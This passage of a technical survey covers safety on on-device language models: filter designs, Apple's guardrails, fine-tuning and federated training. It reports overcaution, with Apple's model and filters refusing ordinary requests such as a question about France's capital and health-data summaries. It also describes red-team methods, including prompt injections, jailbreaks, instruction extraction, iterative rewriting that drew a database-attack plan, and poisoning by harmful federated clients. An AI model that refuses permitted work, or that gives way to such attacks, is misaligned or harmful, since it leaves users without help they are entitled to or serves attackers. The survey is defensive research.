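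The soft prompt made the chat model less capable. The researchers measured the loss on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 processor, using two versions of the method with different distance measures.

| Test | No soft prompt | Total variation version | KL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single instructions followed | 68.9% | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| Prompts with every instruction followed | 58.4% | 53.5% | 57.0% |
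| School mathematics | 52.5% | 48.5% | 45.1% |

The paper calls the loss minimal, which seems generous for mathematics, where the KL version lost about one in seven of the correct answers. A guard model would not have changed any of these answers unless it raised a false alarm. The main results also don't include the rate of false refusals, which would show whether the soft prompt makes the model too cautious.

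Soft prompts did better than the alternatives the researchers tried. An adapter with the same number of trained weights scored up to 20% lower on safety in some settings, and adding a single learned vector to the model's activations sometimes made safety worse. But a soft prompt is specific to the model it was trained on, so a developer who changes the chat model has to train a new soft prompt.

### Comparing a prompt with stored examples

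*MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) describes the newest of these designs, which stores a large collection of harmful and harmless examples, sorted into groups called atlases. An embedding model converts each new prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers that reflect its meaning. The software then finds the most similar examples in every atlas.

If the ten closest harmful examples have an average similarity of 0.82 to the prompt and the ten closest harmless ones average 0.64, the gap of 0.18 suggests that the prompt is harmful. A small classifier with about 1 million parameters estimates the probability of harm from such averages and gaps, the individual similarities, and the 1,024 numbers that represent the prompt. If that probability exceeds a set threshold, the software finds a suitable safe reply instead of passing the prompt on.

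The tests used two 7-billion-parameter models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

| Model and test set | Attack success without MOMAT | With MOMAT | Harmless prompts refused, with or without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, AdvBench | 32.5% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, MaliciousInstruct | 28.0% | 0% | 14.0% |
| Mistral-7B, AdvBench | 68.2% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Mistral-7B, MaliciousInstruct | 67.5% | 0% | 17.0% |

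The last column is encouraging because the filter added no refusals to those the chat models already made, even though the harmless prompts deliberately covered the same topics as the harmful ones. The zeros are harder to interpret because both test sets consist of plainly worded requests, and the paper doesn't describe adding jailbreaks to them. It also doesn't report checking for test requests that closely resemble the stored examples. Such similarity would make the task much easier.

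Memory is the main obstacle on a phone. The speed test used 162,084 stored examples, each with 1,024 numbers of 4 bytes:

162,084 × 1,024 × 4 bytes = 0.66 GB

The embedding model has 0.3 billion parameters and needs another 0.6 GB at 16 bits. The total of nearly 1.3 GB is about three times the size of Meta's small guard. Storing the examples with 8-bit numbers would save 0.5 GB, though the search might not work as well.

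On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, searching the examples took about 150 milliseconds per prompt, not counting the embedding model. Li and colleagues propose a special memory chip that calculates similarities where the data are stored. From a simulation of the chip's circuits, they estimate that it would take 3.2 microseconds for 100 prompts, almost 5 million times faster than the Raspberry Pi, whose time was measured on a real device.

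One person would hardly notice the improvement. By the paper's estimate, the Raspberry Pi uses about 0.8 joules per prompt, so 50 prompts a day would take 40 joules and less than 8 seconds of searching. A phone battery typically holds more than 50,000 joules. A chip like this makes more sense for a gateway that checks messages for many people.

Stored examples could also help developers respond to new jailbreaks. When one spreads, a developer could send phones a thousand examples of it in a 4 MB download, without replacing any model. This would restore a little of the quick response that cloud providers have.

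### Four false alarms a day

The four designs make different demands on a phone. The memory figures for the last three are estimates based on the number of weights and stored values.

| Design | Extra memory | Extra time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.44 GB | up to 2.5 seconds before the verdict | 8.4% in English |
| LiteLMGuard | up to 0.06 GB | about 0.135 seconds | 1.6% or 2.9% |
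| Soft prompt | 0.01 GB | under 10% more computation | no figure |
| MOMAT | about 1.3 GB | 0.15 seconds plus the embedding model | no increase over the chat model's 13% to 17% |

The false-alarm rates come from different test sets, so they can't rank the designs. They do show what a percentage means in daily use. For a person who sends 50 harmless prompts a day, a false-positive rate of 8.4% gives

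50 × 0.084 = 4.2

or about four wrongly blocked prompts a day. If each prompt carried the same independent risk, a day without any false alarm would come about once every 80 days. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, at 4.0%, would wrongly block two prompts a day. In German, the small guard would block almost seven.

Most people would probably see fewer false alarms than in safety tests, because the tests tend to include harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, while everyday requests, such as one for a pasta recipe, usually don't. The false alarms would mainly affect people whose ordinary questions sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist planning a murder scene.

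Harmful prompts are rare, which makes false positives a bigger problem. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a filter with an 8.4% false-positive rate flags about 84 harmless prompts for every harmful one it can catch. An app that shows a stern warning each time would almost always be warning someone whose prompt was harmless. At 50 prompts a day, a filter needs a false-positive rate below 0.3% to keep false alarms to one a week.

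A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the filter's blocking threshold, but then more harmful prompts get through. A developer can also use two filters, with a small classifier reading every prompt and a guard model reading only those the classifier flags. If their mistakes were unrelated, false-alarm rates of 2.9% and 8.4% would combine to 0.24%, or one false alarm in about eight days. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because harmless questions that sound dangerous often trigger both filters. The pair would also catch fewer harmful prompts than either filter alone, since both have to flag a prompt to block it.

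The app could also take a milder step than blocking, such as showing a helpline number above the normal reply when a message might concern self-harm. This does little damage if the filter is wrong.

### What a filter on prompts misses

LiteLMGuard and MOMAT check only the prompt, so they can't catch a harmful reply to a harmless question, such as advice to a landlord that includes a stereotype.

The same gap weakens LiteLMGuard against one of the threats Nakka and colleagues built it for: published models that someone has rigged to misbehave after quantization. The filter stops a user from asking such a model how to make a bomb, but it does nothing if the model gives dangerous medical advice in answer to an ordinary question or adds a security flaw to a program the user requested.

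A filter that reads one message at a time can let through every step of a jailbreak that builds up slowly, because no single message looks harmful. Reading the whole conversation would help, but it takes longer with every turn. Documents and web pages can also bring harmful instructions into the chat model's input. The app has to filter that text as well, and a classifier trained on short questions may handle it badly.

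Llama Guard can check the reply together with the prompt, which closes much of this gap but can make the user wait. Even at 50 tokens per second, about the fastest a phone can run a 3-billion-parameter model, a 400-token reply takes 8 seconds to generate. If the guard checks only finished replies, the user sees nothing for those 8 seconds plus the time the check takes. An app could show the text as it is generated and withdraw it if the guard flags it, but by then the user may have read it. Checking every few sentences is a compromise that requires running the guard several times per reply.

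An app that ships its own filter uses extra memory that another app may need. Nakka and colleagues suggest running one filter as a system service for every app on the phone. Only the maker of the operating system can provide such a service by default.

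## Apple's on-device model and safeguards in the operating system

Since version 26 of Apple's operating systems, released in 2025, apps on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs have been able to send text to a language model that Apple trained, compressed and installed on the device. Apple's filter checks both the text and the model's reply. All apps share the model and the filter, and Apple decides when to replace them. Apple therefore keeps some of the control that other developers lose when their models run on users' devices.

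### A model trained to work at 2 bits

Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes an on-device model with about 3 billion parameters, most of them stored in 2 bits each. Three billion weights at exactly 2 bits would take 0.75 GB, less than half of what an ordinary 4-bit build needs. The table of token vectors uses 4 bits and the key-value cache uses 8. The last 37.5% of the layers reuse the cache of earlier layers, which shrinks the cache by the same share.

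Rounding a finished model to 2 bits usually does serious damage. Apple instead used quantization-aware training, as Meta did for its small guard model. Two bits can distinguish four values, and Apple's are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times a step s:

s = f × largest weight, ignoring its sign / 1.5

The training adjusts the factor f for each table of weights. If the largest weight is 0.6 and f is 1, the four values are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.2. If f falls to 0.5, the values are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the weight of 0.1 stays the same but the weight of 0.6 shrinks to 0.3. After this training, Apple adds small adapters to recover some of the lost quality.

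The compressed model keeps most of its ability. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.8 to 64.4, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 85.1 to 82.3. (A shorter overview by Apple (2025) gives a 1.5% improvement on MMLU instead, although Apple updated that page to match the report.)

Neither test measures refusals, and Apple does not seem to have published a comparison of refusals before and after compression. Kadadekar's audit showed why the quality scores can't replace such a comparison. Apple's method offers some reason for optimism because its quantization-aware training repeats the stages of the original training in fewer steps, so it probably trained the model to refuse while using its rounded weights. But the 2025 audit of 66 quantized variants found that this kind of training does not reliably make a build safer. Apple could easily check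 by running its own safety tests on both versions of its model.

### Safety work without published rates

Apple first filters profanity, unsafe material and some personal information out of the training data. After the main training run, it trains the model to handle sensitive topics in several languages. Many of Apple's own features, such as its writing tools, add an adapter to the model, and Apple trains these adapters partly on safety examples. Separate guardrail models, trained partly on examples in each language, intercept harmful prompts.

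Apple also keeps a list of terms that need special handling. A slur in a prompt may trigger a warning in the writing tools or stop the phone from generating a custom emoji. Apple says it may extend the list while it works on a fix for a later model. Such a list is quick to change but catches only the words on it.

For testing, Apple sorts sensitive content into 6 categories and 58 subcategories, including hate speech, controversial topics and stereotypes. Automatic graders and people inside and outside the company graded replies, and Apple compared the results with those of other companies' models. Apple also tested each feature separately and had people in each region try to provoke harmful output.

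The report gives no results from this work, such as a refusal rate, a rate of harmful replies or a false-alarm rate, so an outsider cannot tell whether Apple's filter is better than Llama Guard or whether the model is safer than Llama-3.2-3B.

In June 2026, Apple announced a third generation of models, built in collaboration with Google. AFM 3 Core replaces the 3-billion-parameter model. Graders preferred its answers on 45.6% of text prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. Apple again used quantization-aware training but did not give the number of bits. It reported "significant progress" on safety but gave no figures, and promised a technical report for later that summer.

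AFM 3 Core Advanced, Apple's model for its most capable devices, has 20 billion parameters. Even at 2 bits each, they would take up 5 GB of memory, so the phone keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only part of it into memory. A small block of the model processes the prompt and selects which groups of weights to load, then updates the selection periodically as the model generates text. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at once, depending on the task.

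This design complicates safety testing. Apple based it on a pruning technique, and the phone in effect prunes the model differently for each prompt. In earlier experiments, removing parts of a model sometimes weakened refusal and sometimes strengthened it, so a version with 1 billion active parameters may not refuse the same requests as one with 4 billion. A thorough test would cover every size that Apple's features use.

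### One request through the framework

Apps use the model through a programming interface called the Foundation Models framework. For example, a journal app that summarizes the day's entry in two sentences would open a session, give the model instructions, and send the entry as a prompt.

Apple's guardrails screen the instructions, the prompt and any tool calls, according to WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design and safety for on-device foundation models*, a summary of an Apple conference session. A tool call is a request by the model to run one of the app's functions, such as a calendar search. If the guardrails find no problem, the model writes its reply, which they also check. If either check fails, the app receives a guardrailViolation error instead of the reply.

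The model can also refuse a prompt that the filter has passed, and the app then receives a different error. In both cases, the app's developer decides what the user sees next.

Apple has not published the size of the filter. A component called "instruct_300m.safety" appears in an error message from a 2025 test version, which suggests a model with about 300 million parameters. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the model would take up 0.17 GB, less than half the size of Meta's smallest guard.

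Developers can relax the filter for tasks that transform existing text, such as summarizing a news article. They do this with a setting called permissiveContentTransformations. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a reply that appears to come from Apple's staff describes it as a way to "turn the guardrails off". The same reply warns that the model may refuse anyway. The setting also doesn't cover structured output, in which the model fills in named fields instead of writing free text, as another developer notes in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*

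Apple can replace the model through an ordinary system update. Its *SystemLanguageModel* documentation lists three versions so far, one for systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. People get a new model only when they install the update, but they don't have to find and download it separately.

### Blocked questions about France

Developers have complained mostly about false alarms. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, developers testing early versions of system 26 reported that the filter rejected mainstream political news and articles that mentioned a death. One developer building an offline assistant for campers got errors on more than half of the prompts, including questions about purifying water. In the third test version, the filter blocked a question about the capital of France but allowed the same question about Gondor, a kingdom in *The Lord of the Rings*. Both questions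 worked in the next version.

False alarms can also block help for people in distress when a filter treats self-harm as forbidden content. *Improved Guardrails Error Handling* describes an app that discourages excessive use of social media. Its developers wanted to show a crisis support banner to users in deep distress, so they asked Apple's model to recognise distress in the conversation. The guardrails often blocked the model's answer, so the app had no reliable way to determine when to show the banner.

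In a 2026 conference session, Apple reported that it had refined the guardrails to reduce false positives. In *Foundation Models*, a forum post about the second test version of iOS 27, a health app developer reports that the new model refused every prompt from a feature that summarizes users' own glucose and menstrual-cycle data. The feature had worked on iOS 26. The filter passed these prompts, so relaxing it didn't help.

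These reports can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people rarely post about prompts that worked, and some of the faults were in test versions. They do show that an update can change what an app can do even if the app stays the same. Developers who rely on the model should therefore rerun a set of ordinary prompts, as well as harmful ones, on each new version. According to the apparent Apple reply, the guardrails also depend on the user's region and language settings, so test results from one country may not apply in another.

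### What happened to adapters

On version 26, developers could train their own adapters for Apple's model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB and works with only one version of the model, so developers have to train a new one whenever Apple changes the model.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the examples are harmless. Apple tells developers to evaluate their adapters for safety but leaves them to devise the tests. The filter apparently remained in place around an adapted model, since an Apple command quoted in Crosley's guide to custom adapters loads an adapter together with a guardrails setting. If so, an adapter that weakened the model's refusals would have left the filter working, unless the developer had also relaxed it.

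Apple has since dropped this option. When a developer asked about a toolkit for version 27, someone, again apparently from Apple's staff, replied in *Adapter Training Toolkit* that the company no longer supports adapters. A similar reply in *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit* points developers to Core AI, a separate framework.

This removes one way to weaken Apple's refusals, but it may lead developers who need a specialised model to use one that Apple doesn't control. On the 2026 version of its *Foundation Models framework* page, Apple also invites developers to use other companies' models, including Claude and Gemini, through the same interface. Apple documents the guardrails setting as part of its own model, so an app that uses another model probably has to rely on that model's safeguards or supply its own filter.

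### An outside test of the model and filter together

The security company CyCraft tested Apple's system in June 2025 on a MacBook Pro running the first test version of macOS 26. CyCraft's *A First Look* compares the system with several small models that apparently ran without a filter.

In the first test, CyCraft gave each model a set of rules and then sent 196 prompt injections, here meaning user messages written to override those rules. The second test used 2,280 jailbreak prompts, and the third used 300 prompts written to make the model reveal its instructions. A higher score means a safer result.

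| Test | Apple's model with guardrails | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections blocked | 70.4% | 55.1% | 69.5% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 99.5% | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| Resistance to revealing instructions | 75.9% | 44.1% | 51.7% |

Apple's system blocked 138 of the 196 injections and Llama blocked 108, a difference too large to be explained by chance. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model that runs in the cloud, and Qwen3-4B, which is small enough for a phone, each blocked 69.5% of them, about two fewer than Apple's system.

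CyCraft counted an injection as blocked if the model kept to its rules or if the guardrail stopped the exchange. The 138 blocked injections could therefore be 120 stopped by the guardrail and 18 resisted by the model, or the reverse. A developer who turns the guardrail off needs to know how many the model resisted, because only that protection remains. The jailbreak score has the same problem, since the guardrail stopped most of those prompts before the model replied, and CyCraft gave each of these blocks the full score.

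The comparison therefore measures a system with a filter against models without one. Comparing it with Llama-3.2-3B plus Llama Guard would have been fairer. The test does not show how well Apple's 2-bit model refuses harmful prompts on its own, or whether compression changed its refusals. It also included no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked harmless questions would not have scored lower.

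CyCraft also looked for prompts that could get past both layers. It took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and had another language model rewrite each one repeatedly, using the replies from Apple's model as a guide. Rewritten versions of 13 of the 50 requests (26%) drew technical detail that CyCraft thought an attacker could use. For example, a request for help breaking into a government database became a request for a framework to simulate such attacks, supposedly as a contribution to cybersecurity policy, and Apple's model replied with a step-by-step plan.

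CyCraft describes these replies as gray areas rather than plainly harmful, and a security teacher might have welcomed the plan. The result still shows the limit of a filter that looks for dangerous wording, because the rewritten request asked for much of what the original did without looking like a crime.

Apple recommends writing important rules in capital letters, which takes developers almost no effort. CyCraft tested this advice too, and the share of blocked injections rose from 70.4% to 76.0%, or by 11 prompts. However, a language model rewrote the rules for this test and may have changed more than the capitalization.

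No one seems to have published a comparable independent test of the later versions, so the best outside figures describe an early test version of a model that Apple has since replaced. A new tester could learn more by counting filter blocks and refusals separately, since the app receives a different error for each. For tasks where Apple allows it, the tester could also turn the filter off and measure the model alone.

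### What hardware isolation protects

A company that controls the device can also use the chip to isolate some data or software in a part of memory that apps and even the main operating system cannot read. Two recent systems apply this to language models, and they protect different things.

Google announced Android's on-device AI seal in October 2026. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a protected virtual machine, which works like a small separate computer inside the phone. It is meant to hold the personal data an assistant needs, such as messages, emails and calendar entries, and the data should remain unreadable even if an attacker takes over Android itself. An assistant could search the data and write a summary inside the virtual machine, and only the finished answer would leave it. For now, the seal mainly protects databases, and Google plans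 to connect it later to AICore, the Android service that runs models.

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, protects the model's weights from the phone's owner and from malicious apps. It uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm chips that divides the processor and memory into a normal part and a secure part. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and the phone decrypts them only inside the secure part.

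A simple version of this would be slow. With an 8-bit build of Llama-3-8B, setting up the secure part and loading the weights added 11.6 seconds before the first token. Reading a 512-token prompt took another 164 seconds because the secure part could not use the chip's AI accelerator. TZ-LLM loads and decrypts the weights in the order the model uses them, so computation can start before they have all loaded. It also lets the secure part and the rest of the system take turns using the accelerator.

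The researchers tested it on a small hobbyist board with several models, including Qwen2.5-3B. Keeping a valuable model secret this way added a modest delay. Compared with running the same models in the normal part, the first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average, and text generation was 1.3% to 4.9% slower.

Neither kind of isolation makes the model's answers safer. The same weights give the same reply to a prompt in protected memory as in ordinary memory, so a build that lost its refusals during compression would still lack them, and an ordinary user could still type a harmful request. Isolation also doesn't screen the content of the data it protects. An email containing hidden instructions goes into the protected database with all the others, and the assistant may follow those instructions when it reads the email.

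If the weights are secret, isolation can still hinder an owner who wants to alter the model. But Apple's model was not entirely confined to Apple's devices, because the adapter toolkit for version 26 included model files that developers could run on a Linux machine after joining Apple's developer program and accepting its terms.

Apple leaves many of its smaller models readable. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examined model files from a jailbroken research device and from published system software. It found that 368 of 1,137 files contained unencrypted learned parameters, and it found no check that would detect altered weights while a model was running. The exposed parameters total about 0.39 GB, so they cannot include the complete 3-billion-parameter language model, which would need nearly twice that much space even at 2 bits per weight.

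Secrecy also makes independent testing harder. Kadadekar and Kaya could compare compressed models with their originals because the developers had published the weights. When the weights are unpublished, outsiders can only send prompts and count refusals, and they can't compare the model with its uncompressed version unless the company provides it.

Isolation could improve safety more directly if a phone ran the guard model in the protected area and released a reply only after the guard approved it. Owners would then find the guard harder to switch off than an ordinary program. The guard would still make the same mistakes, including false alarms, and it would take up protected memory alongside the chat model.

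## Fine-tuning on one device and across many

Protected memory can stop an owner from altering a model, but some apps alter the model on purpose. An app can fine-tune it on the owner's messages, reviews and notes so that it drafts replies in the owner's style. This changes the weights that refusals depend on. In principle, a phone that can fine-tune a model could also run safety training, if it has enough memory and power.

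### What training needs beyond the model

For every weight that it changes, a training program has to store three more numbers. One is the gradient, and the other two are running averages that the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) keeps from step to step. Training all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits therefore takes

3 billion × (1 + 3) × 2 bytes = 24 GB

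plus the activations, which have to stay in memory until the program has computed the gradients. If the optimiser's averages take 32 bits each, the total is 36 GB.

An adapter avoids most of this. The program freezes each table of weights W and trains two narrow tables, B and A, whose product it adds:

weights in use = W + B × A

If W has 3,072 rows and columns, it holds 9.4 million weights. With an inner width, or rank, of 8, B and A together hold 49,152 weights, about 0.5% of that number. Only these need the three extra numbers, and the frozen weights can stay at 4 bits. To save more memory, the program can store only the input to each layer and recompute the other activations when it needs them, a technique called gradient checkpointing.

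Geyko and colleagues trained adapters for a 4-bit SmolLM3-3B model on an iPhone 17 Pro. Without checkpointing, iOS terminated the app once examples reached 512 tokens. Checkpointing made it possible to train on examples of 1,024 tokens but slowed training by 15% to 23%. An 8-billion-parameter model could train only on examples of up to 256 tokens, and just 0.3% of the records in the study's user histories were that short.

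Two other teams made different trade-offs. Song and Tang (2025) kept the frozen weights in storage and loaded them one layer at a time (*Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*). Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a phone's AI accelerator with 8-bit and 16-bit weights (*First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*). The first two rows of the table are calculated, and the rest are measured.

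| Training | Memory | Device |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of a 3B model, 16 bits | 24 GB plus activations | Computer with 32 GB or more |
| Adapter on a 16-bit 3B model | 6 GB plus activations | Laptop with 16 GB |
| Adapter on a 4-bit 3B model, 1,024 tokens | 4.1 GB | iPhone 17 Pro, 12 GB |
| The same, 512 tokens | 3.2 GB | iPhone 17 Pro, 12 GB |
| Adapter on a 4-bit 3B model loaded by layer, 256 tokens | 0.66 GB | iPhone 15 Pro Max, 8 GB |
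| Adapter on a 4B model, 8 and 16 bits | about 9 GB | Android phones, 16 GB |

Full training fits on a phone when the model is much smaller. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) describes software that fine-tunes models of up to about 1 billion parameters on ordinary phones, training either all the weights or an adapter.

Time and heat also limit fine-tuning on a single device. Geyko and colleagues' phone lost half its speed within minutes as it warmed up. Training on a history of 405 records took 1.7 hours and used 47% of a battery charge, and a history of 987 records emptied the battery when little more than half the training was done. Song and Tang's method took 18 seconds per example, so 1,000 examples would take 5 hours. Zheng and colleagues' overnight update took about 8 hours with a cooler attached to the phone.

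Safety training uses the same computation, so a phone could run it too. For example, Ye, Chai and colleagues restored a model's refusals with 500 training steps, apparently of 16 examples each (*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, 2024). At 300 tokens per example, that is 2.4 million tokens. At the speed and power use that Geyko and colleagues measured, a phone would need 7.5 hours and nearly two full battery charges to train a 3-billion-parameter model on that many tokens. A developer can do this training once on a server and send every phone the resulting adapter, so doing it on the phone makes sense only if the phone's own fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals.

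### Harmless examples and weaker refusals

Such damage is plausible even when nobody intends it. Huang and colleagues list continuous training on the device as one way an edge model can drift from its safety training.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) loaded Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B at 4 bits and trained adapters on two sets of 14,624 general questions and answers, leaving out anything about safety. They then sent 440 harmful requests to each model. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the model fulfilled substantially more of the requests than it had before training.

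How much safety the models lost depended partly on chance. The researchers repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details like the order of the training examples. After four passes over one dataset, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the harmful requests, depending on the seed. One fine-tuned model criticized the user for a racist request in one reply and complied with the same request in another. A developer who trains one adapter and tests it once can therefore easily misjudge how safe it is.

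Fraser and colleagues also replaced the human-written answers with ones that the Llama model had written itself. Training on these did far less harm, and one pass over one dataset made the model slightly safer. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from new content or a new style of answering, and much less from using an adapter on a 4-bit model. This is a problem for personalisation, which is meant to teach the model something new.

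The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions, which have had little or no refusal training for fine-tuning to remove. This limits how far the results apply to phone assistants.

Personalisation also uses less data. Geyko and colleagues' 405-record run processed 1,215 examples, about a sixtieth as many as Fraser and colleagues' five passes. But it updated the weights after each example, so it made about as many updates (1,215, against roughly 1,140), at half the learning rate. Geyko, Song and Zheng's teams measured how well their models learned but not whether they still refused harmful requests, so nobody knows how much such a run reduces safety.

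Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the damage to safety usually blamed on fine-tuning itself. By choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully, they lowered the rate of unsafe replies, which had been 16%.

An app could also check each new adapter before using it. Refusals are largely decided in the first few tokens, so 20-token replies to 100 harmful prompts would be enough for a rough test. At 30 tokens a second, the phone would generate them in just over a minute. This test can miss a 10-point drop in the refusal rate, but it would catch a collapse. If it did, the app could discard the adapter and keep the original model.

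Some apps can personalize a model without changing its weights by finding a few of the user's relevant records and putting them in the prompt. In Geyko and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy at predicting a user's product ratings from 43.7% to 64.8%. Adding a personal adapter to a model already trained for the task raised accuracy at tagging films from 36.6% to 48.6% on the phone, but similar adapters improved two news tasks by less than a point.

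### A shifted start and a distorted path

A phone usually has to train on top of a quantized (rounded) model, which may make refusals more fragile. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that fine-tuning weakens the refusals of quantized models substantially more than those of full-precision models. It attributes the difference to rounding errors both before and during training.

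An adapter normally starts at zero, so training starts from the rounded weights, W + E, where E is the rounding error. If this error has weakened some refusals, a smaller change from the training data is enough to remove them. The paper calls this the initial safety shift.

The program then computes each gradient from the rounded weights, so each step goes in a slightly different direction than it would with the original weights. The next step starts from weights that are already off, and the differences can build up into what the paper calls a distorted optimization path.

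Zheng and colleagues measured this distortion by comparing the adapter gradients of Qwen3.5-4B with a 32-bit reference. The error was 7.7% with a common 16-bit format, 18.8% at 8 bits and 98.0% at 4 bits, where it was almost as large as the gradient itself. Many of this model's layers carry a running state from token to token, which lets rounding errors accumulate, so models without such layers may have much smaller errors. The measurements also come from an ordinary task and don't directly show how the distortion affects refusals.

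The ICML paper's method, ExSQF, has one remedy for each problem. Before training, it sets the adapter's starting values using the rounding error and a projection onto a "safety matrix". The simplest version of such a start would be

B × A ≈ P(W − rounded W)

where P keeps the part of the correction that bears on safety. A small adapter can't cancel errors spread over millions of weights, so it makes sense to use its limited capacity where refusals depend on it. After training, a refinement step corrects the drift that built up along the way. The paper reports better recovery of refusals than competing methods achieved, including one that worked on a full-precision model, with little loss of performance on the new task.

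Other tests only partly support the claim that quantized models are more vulnerable. In the Q-resafe experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised attack success more in a typical quantized model than in a 16-bit one, but with 100 examples the difference nearly disappeared. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) also used 100 harmful examples, but attack success was higher in the full-precision model (89.4%) than in a 4-bit GPTQ build (83.7%). That gap is smaller than the 9-point difference Fraser and colleagues saw when they changed the random seed.

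The most likely explanation is that a quantized model loses its refusals after fewer bad examples than an unquantized one, but enough bad examples remove nearly all refusals at any precision. If so, ExSQF would help most when the training data is harmless or only slightly contaminated, as it usually is in personalisation.

### Keeping an adapter within safe directions

Le's main experiment tested a repair called Safe LoRA on quantized models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes it as needing no extra training or data, only the weights of the chat model and of the base model it came from. The difference between them,

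V = chat weights − base weights

shows in which directions chat training, including refusal training, moved each layer. The software projects the adapter's change onto these directions and measures how similar the result is to the original change. If the similarity is below a threshold, it keeps only the projected part.

Suppose a layer had two weights, chat training had moved only the first, and the adapter changes the first by 3 and the second by 4. The projection keeps the 3 and drops the 4. The cosine similarity between the original and projected changes is 3/5 = 0.6, so if the threshold were 0.7, the similarity would fall below it and the software would use the projected change.

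Le trained adapters for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogues with summaries, mixed with the 100 harmful examples. The summary score measures overlap with human-written summaries.

| Model | Attack success, adapter alone | With projection | Summary score, adapter alone | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 89.4% | 0.2% | 41.2 | 45.2 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 83.7% | 0.2% | 44.4 | 44.1 |

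These results are striking, but they come from the initial experiments of a three-page paper, on one model and one task. The experiments don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the repaired model may refuse too much. The projection also doesn't guarantee safety, because a change that exactly reversed chat training would lie entirely within the permitted directions, and the software would let it through. Le questions whether directions computed from unrounded weights still fit a model after 4-bit rounding.

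*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) argues that repairs made after fine-tuning strike a poor balance between safety and performance on the new task, so its method adjusts the adapter's starting values, as ExSQF does. In Le's test, the projection lowered the 4-bit model's score by only 0.3 points.

A phone could apply the projection itself if the developer computed the matrices in advance. For an adapter on the query and value tables of Llama-3.2-3B, two of the tables in each attention layer, the projection matrices would take about 0.6 GB at 16 bits. The phone would need only one projection matrix in memory at a time.

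### How federated fine-tuning works

One person's history is often too short to teach a model much. In federated fine-tuning, many devices, called clients, train a shared adapter without sending their data to a server:

1. The server sends the current adapter to a selection of clients.
2. Each client trains it for a few steps on its own examples.
3. The clients send back their changed adapters, which take up perhaps 30 MB each for a 3-billion-parameter model.
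4. The server averages them, usually giving more weight to clients with more examples, and starts the next round with the result.

The average is

new adapter = p₁ × adapter₁ + p₂ × adapter₂ + …

where each p is that client's share of the examples. One client can have a large effect. If two clients raise a weight by 0.02 and a third lowers it by 0.05, the equally weighted average falls by 0.003, so the third client has reversed the others' change.

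The server could take the median instead, which here would be a rise of 0.02. Defences of this kind assume that harmful updates stand out from honest ones, but honest clients' updates also differ from one another because their data differs. A client that trains on harmful requests with helpful answers also teaches the model to answer directly and in detail, as honest clients do with ordinary questions, and the server can't read the examples to tell the two apart.

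Inspecting the updates more closely would also undermine the privacy that training across devices is meant to protect. Geyko and colleagues cite research showing that someone who has the gradients or activations can reconstruct the data behind them. Giving the server more information to identify a harmful client would also expose more of everyone else's messages.

### Three harmful clients in ten

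Ye and colleagues simulated ten clients with 500 examples each, three of which trained on harmful requests with harmful answers. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients, and each trained for ten steps. The model was Llama-2-7B, rounded to 8 bits. It was the base version, so it had to learn to refuse from the honest clients' data, which came from one of two collections of real chats.

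The table shows the share of replies to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe. The harmful clients used either a public dataset or examples written by another language model.

| Condition | LMSYS-Chat, public | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, public | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful clients | 66.2% | 66.2% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Three harmful clients | 26.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 5.8% |
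| Best of six server defences | 27.9% | 16.7% | 14.0% | 10.2% |
| Repair after training | 84.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 72.5% |

The three harmful clients cut the share of safe replies by 31 to 55 percentage points. None of the six defences, which reweight or discard suspicious updates, recovered more than 5.4 points. In a related test, Krum, a defence that favours updates close to the others, gave two honest clients no weight. The harmful clients' updates did not form a separate cluster in the similarity scores.

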